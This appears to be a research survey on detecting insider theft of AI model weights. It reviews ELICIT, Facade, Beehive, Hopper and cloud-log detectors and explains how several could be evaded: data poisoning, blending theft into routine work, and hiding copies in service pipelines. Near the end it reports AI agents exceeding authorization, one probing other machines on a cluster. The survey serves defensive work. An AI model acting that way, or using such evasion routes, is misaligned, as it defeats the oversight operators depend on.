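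A Bayesian network, which applies Bayes' rule to many pieces of evidence, combined the alerts into a threat score between 0 and 1 for each user. Three specialists estimated how often malicious and honest employees would do each of the 76 suspicious activities. Like Canale's formula, the network didn't account for overlap between the activities. The scores can't have been accurate probabilities, since more than 20 honest people a day scored above 0.5.

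A separate red team wrote 15 scenarios based on public spy cases and carried out five of them, some more than once. One member played a system administrator looking for financial information, and another played a disgruntled employee who gathered sensitive documents before leaving. The researchers didn't know the scenarios in advance. An intermediary added one scenario at a time to the recorded data and told them only which month to examine.

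Six completed runs contained 19 days of malicious activity. With the alert threshold at 0.5, ELICIT flagged the insider on 16 of those days, a recall of 84% by user-day. On an average working day, 23 honest users out of 1,548 active users scored above the threshold, a false positive rate of 1.5%. Over the two-month test, that adds up to roughly 1,000 false alerts, compared with 16 true ones.

The ranking was much better than those totals suggest. The insider had the highest score in the company on 12 days and the second highest on three more, so an alert budget of two names a day would have caught the insider on 15 of the 19 days. Maloof and Stephens also report that analysts could dismiss false alerts quickly using the background information ELICIT displayed, but they don't give a time per case.

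ELICIT found five of the six insiders, counting by attack. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 36% to nearly 100%. The researchers also excluded two other runs because a mistaken network setting sent the traffic around their sensors. An employer would have to count those as misses, making the result five of eight.

The insider whom ELICIT missed took software from an internal repository, the closest case in the trial to stealing an AI developer's code or weights. He scored 0.07 and ranked 149th on the first day, and scored 0.04 and ranked 238th on the second. The sensors had recorded his activity, but the researchers had concentrated on documents and had written no detectors for the repository's server. Their success in the rest of the trial depended partly on guessing correctly what an insider would want.

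Nontechnical administrative staff made up 10% of users but accounted for 39% of false alarms, because their jobs involved a lot of activity across many departments. Engineers who maintain shared storage at an AI developer could trigger a disproportionate share of false alarms for the same reason.

Two features of the trial probably made detection easier. The red team kept malicious activity separate from ordinary work so that the intermediary could add and remove it cleanly, but a patient thief could mix the two. The three specialists who helped set the thresholds already knew the network and its users. Another company would need to redo much of that work.

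### PRODIGAL and later trials

ADAMS took up the same approach several years later with real records from employees' computers. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes work on a system called PRODIGAL by a team from SAIC, a defense contractor, and four universities. Monitoring each computer can record activity that never crosses the network, which ELICIT's sensors missed.

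As in the ELICIT trial, an independent red team created the malicious activity. Senator and colleagues combined detectors that searched for scenarios experts already suspected with others that looked for unusual indicators or for statistical patterns across many measurements. This combination addresses ELICIT's failure with the software repository, because a general anomaly detector can flag activity for which nobody has written a specific rule, but only if that activity is unusual.

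To make their planted insiders believable, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues wrote the test cases in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* as episodes of a fictional crime series. They converted the characters' actions into timed records and placed these among the activity of real users. A story gives an insider a motive, relationships and a sequence of decisions, which a randomly generated burst of downloads would lack, but it still reflects what its writers think an insider would do.

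PRODIGAL's developers later tested whether their system could find threats they hadn't anticipated. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues ran it on eight months of real monitored activity without knowing which scenarios had been planted or when they occurred. The system combined several anomaly detectors that needed no labeled examples, and the paper reports that it detected a large variety of planted cases. This result is more relevant to an employer than success on familiar scenarios, because a company can't list every possible theft in advance.

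These trials are more than a decade old, and ELICIT's data date from 2005. Employees then kept documents on shared drives and often took information out on paper. Cloud storage, remote work and AI agents have changed what records companies collect and how insiders can take data, so the old detection rates can't be applied to a current product. The method is still used, and Google has since evaluated Facade with a red team.

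### Theft of files that a person uses every day

In *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (2009), Caputo, Maloof and Stephens pointed out that even correctly set access controls can't stop a rogue employee who legitimately needs the information. ELICIT addressed this by looking for people who strayed outside their duties, but a researcher can steal the weights assigned to him without doing so.

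None of the scenarios described above involves such a researcher. When ELICIT detected people gathering unrelated information, it relied on unusual searches and heavy browsing. Jax in OrgForge-IT collects files from several departments, and the angry employee in the CERT example becomes less punctual before uploading documents.

A developer could test whether its monitoring detects the theft of model weights by an employee assigned to work with them. A red-team member would join a fine-tuning team and do ordinary work for several months, until the monitoring had learned a baseline. He would then take a dummy checkpoint of realistic size, using only the access his job required and mixing the theft with his normal work. The investigators wouldn't know who would take it or when. The developer could also measure false alarms by counting the alerts raised by his colleagues' legitimate copying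 during the same months. If the monitoring missed all of 20 such thefts, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that its recall for this kind of theft was below 14%.

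## Systems in daily use at large companies

Google has published the most detailed account of a behavior detector that a large company uses on its own staff. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, the detector, Facade, has been Google's last line of defense against insiders since 2018. Google, which has more than 100,000 full-time employees as well as contractors and temporary staff, took several years to connect Facade to all the logs it needed. In its first weeks, Facade exposed several serious incidents that nobody had suspected, though the paper describes them only in general terms.

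### How Facade scores one access

Facade analyzes records of people opening documents, querying database tables, and sending requests to internal websites and services. It splits each record into an action, which describes the item, and a context, which describes the person who accessed it.

Facade represents an action as a list of everyone who has opened the item before, weighted by how often they opened it. If Ana opened a design document six times, Ben three times and Carla once, the list is Ana 0.6, Ben 0.3 and Carla 0.1. Facade ignores the document's text and doesn't distinguish between viewing, running and sharing, so engineers can add almost any log that records a person, an item and a time.

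The context is mainly a list of the person's coworkers, which Facade compiles from four sources:

- People who attend the same meetings, with more weight for frequent meetings and small ones.
- People who review each other's code, with more weight for frequent and recent reviews.
- People who have the same manager, and at half weight those who share only their manager's manager.
- People in the same cost center, an accounting unit that corresponds to a broad area of the business.

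The context also includes job type and length of employment, but not the person's identity. Facade updates the context daily, so it can score new hires and people who have just changed teams by comparing them with their current colleagues, without waiting months for enough new history to build a personal baseline.

Neural networks called towers then convert these lists into vectors, which are rows of numbers. One tower handles contexts, and each type of item has its own action tower. Google borrowed this design from recommendation systems, which use it to match people with videos or products they might like. Training moves the vectors for a context and an action closer together if people with those coworkers tend to open items with that history.

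The anomaly score is the cosine distance between the two vectors, which depends on the angle between them. Facade scales every vector to length 1, so the formula is simply

score = 1 − (context · action)

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The vectors contain no negative numbers, so scores run from 0 to 1. For example, suppose a person's context is (0.8, 0.6). A document at (0.6, 0.8) scores 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, and one at (0, 1) scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The second document is the more unusual one for her to open. Real vectors are much longer.

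### Training without examples of theft

Google has too few known insider incidents to train a network on them, and it expects the next one to look different. To train Facade, its engineers create artificial examples of suspicious access by mismatching real records. If Alice opened a payroll table and Bob opened a chip design, the training data include both events as normal. The data also include Alice's context paired with the chip design and Bob's with the payroll table, both labeled as anomalous. Training uses ten mismatched pairs for every real one.

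Some mismatched pairs are perfectly ordinary, for instance when Alice and Bob work on the same team. Kantchelian and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that these errors don't matter with enough data. They also prove that an ideally trained network ranks events by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(action given context) / P(action)

Lift is the probability of an action among people with a given context, divided by its probability across the company. A low lift gives a high anomaly score.

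Suppose that opening a certain checkpoint accounts for one in 1,000 accesses by the fine-tuning team but only one in a million across the company. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a lift of 1,000, so Facade gives a team member's access a very low score. If the checkpoint accounts for one in 100 million accesses by accountants, their lift is 0.01 and their score is high. Dividing by the company-wide rate keeps Facade from flagging an access just because few people ever open the file.

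### From ten billion events to ten people

Google's logs contain about 10 trillion actions a year. Facade keeps only one record for each person and item in any two-hour period. It also drops items that more than 2,000 people open in a day and the first access to any item, which has no history to compare it with. This leaves about 10 billion events a year, or 27 million a day.

Google's Facade has a false positive rate as low as 0.0003% for single events, according to the paper's abstract. At 27 million events a day, that rate still produces about 80 false alerts daily. Google says it aims to stay within ten audits a day, so Facade has two further steps to reduce the number of alerts.

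The first step removes high-scoring events that colleagues have in common. If people with similar coworkers open similar items at about the same time, they probably have the same legitimate reason. Facade measures both kinds of similarity by the distance between vectors and discards an event if enough other people have a close match, which in Google's evaluation meant one other person. This filter made no noticeable difference for documents but nearly halved the false positive rate for database tables. For web and service requests, it reduced the rate more than twentyfold at the strictest thresholds.

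Kantchelian and colleagues consider the filter safe from manipulation because it would be much harder for an attacker to control several employees than one. But a thief could get past the filter without an accomplice if an honest colleague happened to be opening similar files.

The second step gives each person a single score for the past seven days. Facade groups similar actions into clusters, takes the highest score in each cluster, and adds those scores together. Adding up all of a person's event scores would penalize busy people, since loading one web page can generate many requests.

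For example, suppose one employee sends 200 requests to an unfamiliar service, each scoring 0.6. Another opens a chip design, a finance table and a security report, which score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A simple sum would give the first employee 120 and the second 2.4. If the 200 requests form one cluster and the other three items each form their own, the first employee scores 0.6 and the second still scores 2.4. The method gives higher scores to people who do several different unusual things.

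Facade's clustering should also prevent an attacker from lowering the score by adding a lot of ordinary work, which would be easy if Facade used an average. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that the clustering doesn't guarantee this in every case.

If analysts examine the ten highest-scoring people out of 100,000 each day, they examine 0.01% of the workforce. This matches the abstract's other false positive rate, which is per person per day.

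### Fifteen volunteers at Google

To test Facade, Google asked 15 employees to act as insiders for two weeks, using the access they already had. Most were software engineers, and all were interested in security and knew the company's internal tools. They chose a target from a playbook and decided for themselves how to look for information about it. Up to four people worked on each target, and they could cooperate. Company policy didn't allow them to take any data out.

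The four targets were a media-sharing platform, a forthcoming hardware product, AI research and security research. The AI research target included unpublished papers, source code and model weights. Investigators used the volunteers' reports to identify 980 events that were clearly part of an attack, 325 of them aimed at AI research.

Google trained the network on one year of activity ending 90 days before the exercise. The table shows how many attack events analysts would find by auditing the highest-scoring events, without combining them by person. The daily totals assume 10 billion events a year.

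| Share of events audited | Events to audit each day | Attack events found |
|---|---:|---|
| 3 in 1,000,000 | About 80 | The highest-scoring one |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 270 | Four, all aimed at the hardware product |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 2,700 | Almost 10% of the hardware events, plus events from two other targets |

The 0.0003% false-positive rate in the abstract applies only to the highest-ranked of the 980 attack events. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the system detects 0.4% of attack events, and analysts would have audited about 3,800 events over the two weeks to find four of them.

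Kantchelian and colleagues argue that low recall on individual events is acceptable because one discovery leads to an investigation that can uncover the rest. Many of the missed events were also harmless in themselves, such as looking up names in the staff directory. But they found that auditing single events was too expensive for daily use, and analysts tired of switching between unrelated cases.

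The results by person are much better. With ten audits a day, analysts would reach three or four of the 15 attackers, a recall of 20% to 27%. Simpler ways of combining a person's scores, such as the sum, average or maximum, needed orders of magnitude more audits to do as well. The paper doesn't break down the three or four attackers by target, so the result isn't a detection rate for people seeking AI research.

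Fifteen attackers are also too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval for three out of 15 is 4% to 48%, and it assumes the attackers acted independently, which some may not have.

Ten audits a day for two weeks is 140 audits, and about 97% of them would have been of people who weren't attackers. In an ordinary year with one such thief, analysts would carry out 3,650 audits at the same daily rate. At the recall measured in the test, that comes to roughly 16,000 audits for every thief they found.

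The evaluation skips anyone whom analysts have audited in the past seven days. This increased the number of attackers found at every budget, because people's scores stay high for days and analysts would otherwise keep auditing the same people. But with some of the simpler scoring methods, analysts audited attackers before they had done anything wrong and then couldn't audit them again in time.

Google's figures also depend on the assumption that an analyst who audits an attacker always recognizes the attack. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, because analysts outside a person's team often lack the background to interpret even a few very unusual actions.

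### Aging, mislabeled data and poisoning

Google's engineers trained further versions of Facade on data that ended immediately before the exercise, 180 days before and 365 days before. They performed about equally well at the strict thresholds that matter for detection. A year-old network still works because the lists of coworkers and past users it receives are current, and only its internal settings are old.

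The engineers also tested how much error in the training data Facade could tolerate. Detection improved slightly when up to 5% of the examples labeled anomalous were actually normal events. Performance clearly declined when mismatched pairs, which should have been labeled anomalous, made up 1% or more of the data labeled normal.

The researchers tested deliberate poisoning by copying the volunteers' attack events into the training data and labeling them normal. With up to four copies of each event, analysts auditing one event in 100,000 could still find some of the attack. When they audited one in 10,000, detection still worked with up to 16 copies. With 256 or more copies, Facade did worse than random selection.

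Making 256 copies of 980 events produces about 250,000 records, or 0.0025% of a year's data. A patient employee could create 256 records for each item he wants. Facade keeps one record per item every two hours, so opening a file throughout an eight-hour day adds about four records. He would reach 16 records in four working days and 256 in 64 working days. The poisoning would take effect only when Google next trained the network, and his first access would already have received a high score.

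Repeated access also has a faster effect that doesn't depend on retraining. Each time an employee opens a file, he accounts for more of the history that Facade uses to score access to it. If 20 members of another team have each opened a file once, an outsider who opens it on 20 separate occasions accounts for half of its history. Kantchelian and colleagues confirm in the peer-reviewed version of the paper that repeated access lowers the score, but note that the first access still scores highly.

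An attacker could also change his context by scheduling meetings with the target team or reviewing its code. Kantchelian et al. expect coworkers to notice this. That seems reasonable for a stranger who schedules meetings with a chip-design team, but less so for an AI researcher who proposes a joint project with a neighboring team.

### Facade and the theft of model weights

Google's volunteers followed instructions to look for sensitive information outside their normal area of work, and the investigators didn't count actions connected with the volunteers' usual duties. The results therefore apply to an engineer on another product who goes looking for model weights, or to an outsider who does so using a stolen account. The results don't measure how well Facade detects theft by researchers who already access weights for their jobs.

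Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade is unsuitable for detecting malicious actions that look like a person's everyday work. This is its main limitation, and Google relies on other defenses for sensitive files that are relevant to an employee's job. A better network wouldn't help, because the lift formula gives a very high lift to a fine-tuner who opens his own team's checkpoint. Even a perfectly trained Facade would rank his theft among the most ordinary events in the company.

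Several design choices that work well for documents also discard evidence that matters for weights:

- Facade treats opening and sharing an item alike, so it can't use the difference between loading a checkpoint for an experiment and sending it to someone else.
- It measures no volume. Reading one part of a file and reading all of it ten times in two hours can produce the same record.
- A new checkpoint has little or no access history, and Facade drops the first access altogether.
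- The filter for common events may remove a theft that takes place while colleagues are opening the same new checkpoint.
- Facade needs a stable identifier for each item, and Google has not found a good one for commands that people type by hand. Researchers often copy large files with such commands.

The system is better suited to protecting research secrets, because opening a single page of notes can produce a high score if the reader has no connection with the people who normally open it. This advantage disappears where staff routinely read other teams' code, because the lift for such access is close to 1.

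An AI developer could probably audit a larger share of its staff than Google can. At a company with 2,000 employees, ten audits a day cover 0.5% of the workforce, while covering the same share at Google would take 500. Auditing a larger share might raise recall for employees who search outside their own work, but a smaller company would also have much less activity to train the network on.

Kantchelian, Bursztein and Neo (2025) presented an open-source version of Facade in *FACADE High-Precision Insider Threat Detection Using Contrastive Learning*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. The peer-reviewed paper, published at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026, reports the same test results and also states that Facade's way of describing people by their coworkers doesn't apply to service accounts or AI agents. Google has released the code but not the trained network or the logs,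 which contain usernames and other confidential information. Other companies can therefore build a similar detector but can't check Google's results.

### Beehive at EMC

Two older studies also used complete logs from large companies but looked for different threats. *Beehive* (Yen, Oprea and colleagues) analyzed two weeks of activity at EMC, a data-storage company, in April and May 2013. It searched for infected computers and for employees who broke company rules, for example by using file-sharing programs.

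EMC's systems produced about 1.4 billion log messages a day. Much of the work went into making them usable, because devices recorded times in different time zones and computers' network addresses kept changing. Beehive then calculated 15 daily measurements for each employee's computer, including how many new websites it contacted, how many of its connections the company's filter blocked, and how often it made bursts of connections.

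Beehive used a clustering method to group computers that behaved alike. Most fell into one very large group, and Beehive reported those farthest from it. On weekdays, between 27,000 and 35,000 computers were active.

Beehive reported 784 incidents, an average of 56 a day. Yen and colleagues investigated all of them by hand and passed 81 that they couldn't explain to EMC's security team. After the first round, the incidents divided as follows:

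| Finding | Incidents | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malware | 117 | 15% |
| Suspicious, passed to the security team | 81 | 10% |
| Breach of company rules | 309 | 39% |
| Automated activity, heavy browsing or uncategorized sites | 277 | 35% |

The security team identified 44 of the 81 suspicious cases as malware, adware or spyware, and decided that 26 others needed further investigation. Only eight of the 784 incidents Beehive reported had also triggered EMC's existing security tools, so Beehive was finding things that those tools missed, including malware infections.

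The system's precision depends on what the company considers worth finding. About a quarter of the incidents were malware or suspicious, or about 65% if rule-breaking is included. Much of that rule-breaking was video streaming, instant messaging and visits to blocked sites, which a security team looking for theft would treat as false alarms.

The number of daily incidents is a poor measure of how much was wrong at EMC, because Yen and colleagues set Beehive to continue until it had found at least 50 unusual computers a day. It would have reported about as many on a day when nothing had happened.

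Beehive would also be poor at detecting the theft of model weights. None of its 15 measurements counts the amount of data sent, although EMC's logs recorded it. An employee could upload a terabyte to a popular cloud service over a few connections without changing any of the measurements much. Copying the weights to another server inside the company might not appear in the web logs.

### Hopper at Dropbox

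*Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021), a study at the file-storage company Dropbox, covers a later stage of an intrusion. An attacker who takes over one employee's laptop often has to move through other machines to reach something valuable, which security staff call lateral movement. Hopper looks for a chain of logins in which the person switches to someone else's credentials and then reaches a machine that their own credentials couldn't open.

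Login records are hard to interpret because they show single steps rather than chains. Suppose Dana and Eli both log in to a shared server, and an hour later somebody uses Eli's account to log in from there to a sensitive machine. That person may be Eli, or someone who logged in to the server as Dana and then used Eli's stolen password. Hopper works out which earlier logins could have led to each later one.

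If the switch of credentials is clear, fixed rules decide whether to raise an alert. If it is ambiguous, Hopper scores how unusual the chain is compared with those of the past 30 days. In the main test, it raised an alert for any ambiguous chain at least as suspicious as the 150th most suspicious from that period, which corresponds to a budget of five alerts a day.

The data covered 15 months and 784 million logins by 634 accounts on 2,327 machines. Ho and colleagues filtered out printing, routine automation and other logins that gave nobody real access, which left about 3.5 million. Dropbox had never detected a real case of lateral movement, so the researchers used one attack by the company's red team and generated 326 more with a program. Some of the simulated attackers spread as widely as they could, and others used only routes that employees had used before.

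Hopper detected 309 of the 327 attacks, or 94.5%. It ranked the red team's attack as the most suspicious of that day's ambiguous chains. Over 396 days, it raised 3,560 false alarms, about nine a day. An earlier detector that flagged unusual single logins raised 27,927 false alarms while detecting the same number of attacks.

Fixed rules, not anomaly scores, caused 62% of Hopper's false alarms. About 920 false alarms came from one routine task, in which administrators at a remote office used their privileged accounts to set up laptops for new owners. An exception for that task would have removed roughly a quarter of all false alarms, but a thief with an administrator's account might then be able to use the exception too.

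Half of the 18 missed attacks went undetected because Dropbox's records listed the wrong type or owner for a machine. In the other nine, the simulated attacker used only routes that the account's real owner had taken on at least three earlier days. Raising the budget from five to 11 alerts a day would have caught all nine.

Hopper's recall is high partly because it targets attackers who have to use another person's credentials, which honest employees rarely do and which leaves a distinct sign in the logs. The simulation also produced only attackers of this kind. A researcher who copies weights with his own account never switches credentials or enters a machine he is not authorized to access, so his theft falls outside Hopper's definition of an attack.

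The table compares the three systems. Their populations differ, so the rates in the third row are only a rough guide to the workload at a company of another size.

| | Beehive | Hopper | Facade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | About 30,000 computers on a weekday | 634 accounts | More than 100,000 people |
| Alerts or audits a day | 56 | 9 | 10 |
| Daily alerts as a share of those monitored | 0.2% | 1.4% | 0.01% |
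| Known attacks in the test | None | 327, all but one simulated by software | 15 volunteers |
| Attacks detected | Not measurable | 94.5% | 20% to 27% |
| Harmless or unrelated alerts | 35%, or 75% if rule-breaking counts as harmless | Every alert apart from the planted attacks | About 97% |

At Hopper's rate, a company the size of Google would receive about 1,400 alerts a day. Google's researchers object similarly to studies based on the CERT dataset, because the false positive rates of around 1% in those studies would be unmanageable at Google. Facade's designers accept that it will miss most attackers in exchange for a much lower false positive rate.

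### Thefts that nobody found

All three studies count false alarms in real activity, which makes them more useful than simulations for estimating an analyst's workload, but they can't measure how many real thefts a system missed. EMC's data contained few known threats because its other tools had already blocked or removed them, so Yen and colleagues could only investigate what Beehive reported. At Dropbox, either no lateral movement took place or every tool missed it. The logs would look the same in both cases, so some of the alerts Ho and colleagues counted as false could have been real.

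The most important missing figure for Facade is its record against real insiders. Google reports early successes but not how many incidents Facade has found or missed since 2018. A fair estimate of recall would have to include every theft later discovered by any means, including Linwei Ding's, which took place at Google while Facade was in use. If Facade's recall against real insiders who search outside their work is close to its recall against the volunteers, it misses about three for each one it finds. No comparable estimate exists for people who steal the files they normally use.

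Companies also choose which results to publish, and a firm whose detector failed has little reason to disclose it. Google Research's profile page for Sadegh Momeni, one of Facade's developers, summarizes another Google detector that reduces up to 250 billion events a day to a handful of tickets. The page reports that precision improved as analysts gave feedback, but gives no figure for missed attacks.

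Operators could estimate part of what they miss by comparing independent ways of finding incidents. Suppose that over several years monitoring identifies ten insiders and reports from colleagues identify six, with two people on both lists. Monitoring caught two of the six people colleagues reported, which suggests that it catches about one in three insiders and that there were about 30 in total. The two methods together found 14, leaving about 16 undiscovered. With numbers this small, the estimate would be very uncertain. It would also be too low if the same people tend to escape both methods. For example, both might miss a researcher who copies only his own team's checkpoints and gives his colleagues no reason to suspect him.

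## Service accounts and AI agents

Service accounts do most of the reading and writing of checkpoints at an AI developer, and training is only part of that work. An evaluation pipeline, which tests models automatically, reads each new checkpoint soon after it appears. A replication service copies checkpoints to a second data center as a backup. Deployment can involve far more data, since putting a one-terabyte model on 200 machines could mean reading 200 terabytes in an afternoon.

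These jobs need complete files and run at all hours. A researcher who reads a whole checkpoint at three in the morning might prompt a call to their manager, but the same activity is normal for a training job. Google's Facade doesn't cover service accounts.

### Whether machine accounts are easier to baseline

Some service accounts behave more regularly than people do, so any departure from their routine should stand out. Suppose the replication service copies a one-terabyte checkpoint four times a day, and its daily volume has a standard deviation of 0.1 terabytes. A fifth copy gives a volume score of (5 − 4) / 0.1 = 10, which is easy to detect.

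Both accounts belong to software, but only the replication service runs on a timetable. The evaluation account does whatever researchers ask of it, so its activity varies with their work. It might read 20 checkpoints on an average day, none on a quiet one and 60 before a deadline. If its standard deviation is 15 terabytes, one extra copy on an average day scores 0.07.

Uetz and colleagues tested a related assumption, that harmless automated tasks repeat on a schedule and attacks don't, by giving higher scores to security alerts that occurred irregularly. Across their eight datasets, the average AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.57, depending on the period examined, which is close to guessing. Two of the datasets came from the same simulated attack, one recorded by a network monitor and the other by a monitor on the computers. With a one-day period, the AUROC was 0.95 for the network alerts but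 only 0.01 for the computer alerts, where nearly every real alert ranked below the harmless ones. Attackers also use automated tools, which can be as repetitive as a backup job. However, they scored alerts rather than accounts, and four of the datasets covered less than two hours, too short to reveal a daily schedule.

### Machine accounts in the Los Alamos data

The best-known public records of machine accounts on a real network come from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which released 58 days of anonymized logs in 2015. *Lateral Movement Detection via Time-aware Subgraph Classification on Authentication Logs* (2024) reports that the logs contain 1,648,275,307 events from 12,425 users and 17,684 computers. A red team attacked the network during the first 30 days, and *Multilayer Block Models for Exploratory Analysis of Computer Event Logs* (2022) notes that the data include labels for the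 team's remote logins.

Many of the other logins belong to computer accounts, which let a machine identify itself to the network. According to *Unified Host and Network Data Set* (2017), which describes a later data release from the laboratory, the names of these accounts end in a dollar sign. A computer account represents a machine rather than a particular program, so it is only a rough substitute for a training or deployment account.

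Researchers often removed service and machine accounts before testing their detectors. *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models for Open Vocabulary Event-Level Cyber Anomaly Detection* (2017) kept only events linked to a user. *Recurrent Neural Network Attention Mechanisms for Interpretable System Log Anomaly Detection* (2018) discarded every log line that listed a machine as the source user. *ADSAGE* (2020) dropped system accounts and special aliases, which left almost 12,000 users. These choices are understandable in research on human behavior, but the resulting scores don't measure how well the detectors work on machine accounts.

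In *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, Larroche (2026), of the French national cybersecurity agency, restored the missing logins by including every remote login by every type of account. The resulting data cover 16,159 machines and about 369.6 million events, of which 702, or one in 526,000, are malicious. He trained three widely cited detectors on the first 41 hours, before the attack began, and then tested them.

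The table compares his results with the original ones. Average precision is the mean of a detector's precision over all levels of recall, so it falls sharply when many harmless events rank near the top.

| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, Larroche | Average precision, original | Average precision, Larroche |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Argus | 0.998 | 0.984 | 32.27% | 0.09% |
| Euler | 0.991 | 0.980 | 5.23% | 0.02% |
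| Pikachu | 0.940 | 0.783 | Not reported | 0.00% |

Argus still ranks events far better than chance. A random ranking of these data would have an average precision of about 0.0002%, and Argus's is more than 400 times higher. But an AUROC of 0.984 means about 1.6% of harmless events rank above a typical malicious one. With 369.6 million events, that is 5.8 million harmless logins, or roughly 100,000 per day of the test.

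Machine accounts didn't cause the whole decline. Larroche also restored other login protocols and users that earlier studies had left out, and counted every event separately, whereas some studies had merged repeated logins. He doesn't give separate false positive rates for human and machine accounts, which would be the most direct test of whether machines are easier to baseline.

The test is also limited because almost all of the red team's logins came from one computer during a single simulated intrusion, and none used a computer account. Researchers can therefore use the data to measure how many false alarms a detector raises on a network full of machine activity, but not whether it would notice someone misusing a computer account. Larroche argues for keeping these accounts in the test because they can log in remotely and may have extensive permissions.

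### A study of cloud accounts

Newer evidence comes from the cloud, where AI developers often run training and evaluation. Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues at the security vendor CrowdStrike analyzed 60 days of activity at five organizations that use Amazon's cloud (*Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks*, 2026). Their model learned which accounts normally use which resources, such as storage areas, and updated its memory as new events arrived. The researchers trained it on the first 95% of the records and tested it on the rest, which covered roughly the last three days.

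The model raised 1,066 alerts after the researchers grouped related events within 30-minute windows. That came to about one an hour or less at four organizations and 11 an hour at the largest. A cloud security expert judged 942 of the alerts, or 88%, to pose no risk and rated ten as medium risk or higher. A simpler detector based on rules and counts raised 3,358 alerts, only one of which was medium risk or higher.

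Most of the riskier events seemed to involve people's accounts, such as when someone changed or deleted logging settings through a web browser. This somewhat supports the idea that automated activity is easier to recognize as normal. But the expert reviewed only events that one of the two detectors had flagged, so Nandan and colleagues couldn't estimate how many attacks both had missed. A thief who used a service account for its usual operations might not have triggered either detector.

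The model's design makes that kind of miss likely. It treats repeated events as increasingly normal, and it failed to flag one person's deletion of a storage area because the same account had recently performed other operations there. An evaluation account might use the same checkpoint store thousands of times a day. The model also records the name of the storage area but not the file or the amount of data, so reading one checkpoint could look the same as reading every checkpoint in the store.

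### Shared accounts, new accounts and software releases

When many people send jobs through one service account, its baseline describes their combined activity. If n people use the account, and their daily volumes vary independently with the same standard deviation s, an extra volume x scores

x / (s × √n)

If one researcher's data transfers have a standard deviation of 300 gigabytes, an extra copy of a one-terabyte checkpoint adds 3.3 standard deviations. If 25 such researchers share an account, the same copy adds only 0.67. The storage log also lists only the account, so an investigator has to find the job in the scheduler's records to see who submitted it.

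Cloud logs can also leave it unclear who was responsible for an event, because people and programs often take on a temporary role, with its own permissions, before they do anything else. Nandan and colleagues used access keys and session names to trace each event to the original account. When that failed, they used the identifier in the event itself, which may not reveal who was responsible.

New accounts have no baseline. A developer may create an identity for one training job and delete it a few hours later. The software could give that identity the baseline of earlier jobs of the same type, but then anyone able to start that type of job would get an identity with an established baseline.

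Nandan and colleagues found that routine creation of cloud resources could also cause bursts of false alerts, so they filtered the alerts with a second model that compares accounts with types of operation and ignores the resource involved. This filter could reduce false alerts about new scratch storage, but it could also hide the first time an evaluation account reads a checkpoint store that it has no reason to use.

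A software release can change the baselines of hundreds of service accounts at once. Suppose a developer has 400 service accounts, and a weekly update to shared code changes how 300 of them read data. If each of the 300 triggers one alert per release, the developer gets 15,600 false alerts a year. Turning off alerts for 24 hours after each release would avoid most of these, but it would leave those accounts unmonitored for 52 days a year. The engineers who schedule releases would know which days. A frozen reference, which stops slow drift, would need replacing after every such release.

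A faulty software release can also train the detection model to ignore warning signs. A new version that lacks a permission it needs may produce thousands of "access denied" errors, which can also indicate an intruder trying different resources. Nandan and colleagues noticed that a model trained during such a burst would treat the errors as routine. They therefore trained theirs to score these errors as suspicious however common they were, at the risk of more false alarms from broken software.

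### An insider who maintains the pipeline

A service account best hides theft by the engineer who maintains its software. If he changes an evaluation pipeline to keep an additional copy of each checkpoint, the account still reads the same files at the same times. The account is then as likely to read a checkpoint on a harmless day as during the theft, so the read has a likelihood ratio of 1. His own account may show only an edit to code that he edits every week.

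The useful evidence is the code history and the destination of the copy. RAND's requirement that two people approve changes to sensitive code gives a colleague a chance to question the edit, although a reviewer on a small team may trust the person who knows the pipeline best. The destination is easier to check automatically. An evaluation pipeline should need to write to only a few places, so the company can list them and raise an alert when the pipeline writes anywhere else.

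RAND's strictest monitoring rule, under which every communication must match a known use, is much more practical for service accounts than for researchers. Software behaves regularly, so someone can list what a service account should do without having to learn it from past behavior. The maintainer of the pipeline that uses the account must not be able to change this list alone.

### AI agents and human baselines

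AI agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a command line. They may have their own credentials or use an employee's. Like a service account, an agent can run all night, but its tasks vary as much as a researcher's do.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and are running more experiments. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported the same month that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August.

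If these agents use employees' accounts, they weaken the baselines UEBA relies on. For the researcher in the first example, reading an extra 35 gigabytes in a day scored 3.5. Suppose she starts running agents overnight, and her account now averages 200 gigabytes a day with a standard deviation of 80. An extra 35 gigabytes now scores 0.44, and activity at three in the morning is no longer unusual. If her whole team adopts agents in the same month, comparing her with her peers won't help either.

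Agents also make it harder to tell who did something. An unusual login under an employee's name could come from the employee, an agent following her instructions, an agent exceeding them, or an outsider using her account. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed several cases of agents acting beyond what their users had authorized. In one case, which it judged low severity, an agent explored other machines in its owner's part of the computing cluster without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach other employees' machines. An access log that recorded only the owner's name would make her appear to be searching outside her work.

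Giving each agent its own identity, linked to the employee and the task, would make attribution much easier and keep the agent's activity out of the employee's baseline. But each new agent would have no history, like an account created for a single training job, and a company might have tens of thousands of agents running at once.

### Monitoring what an agent is trying to do

An agent's behavior can also be judged against its assigned task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each step an agent takes may look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the sequence as it develops for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's restrictions or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent should continue.

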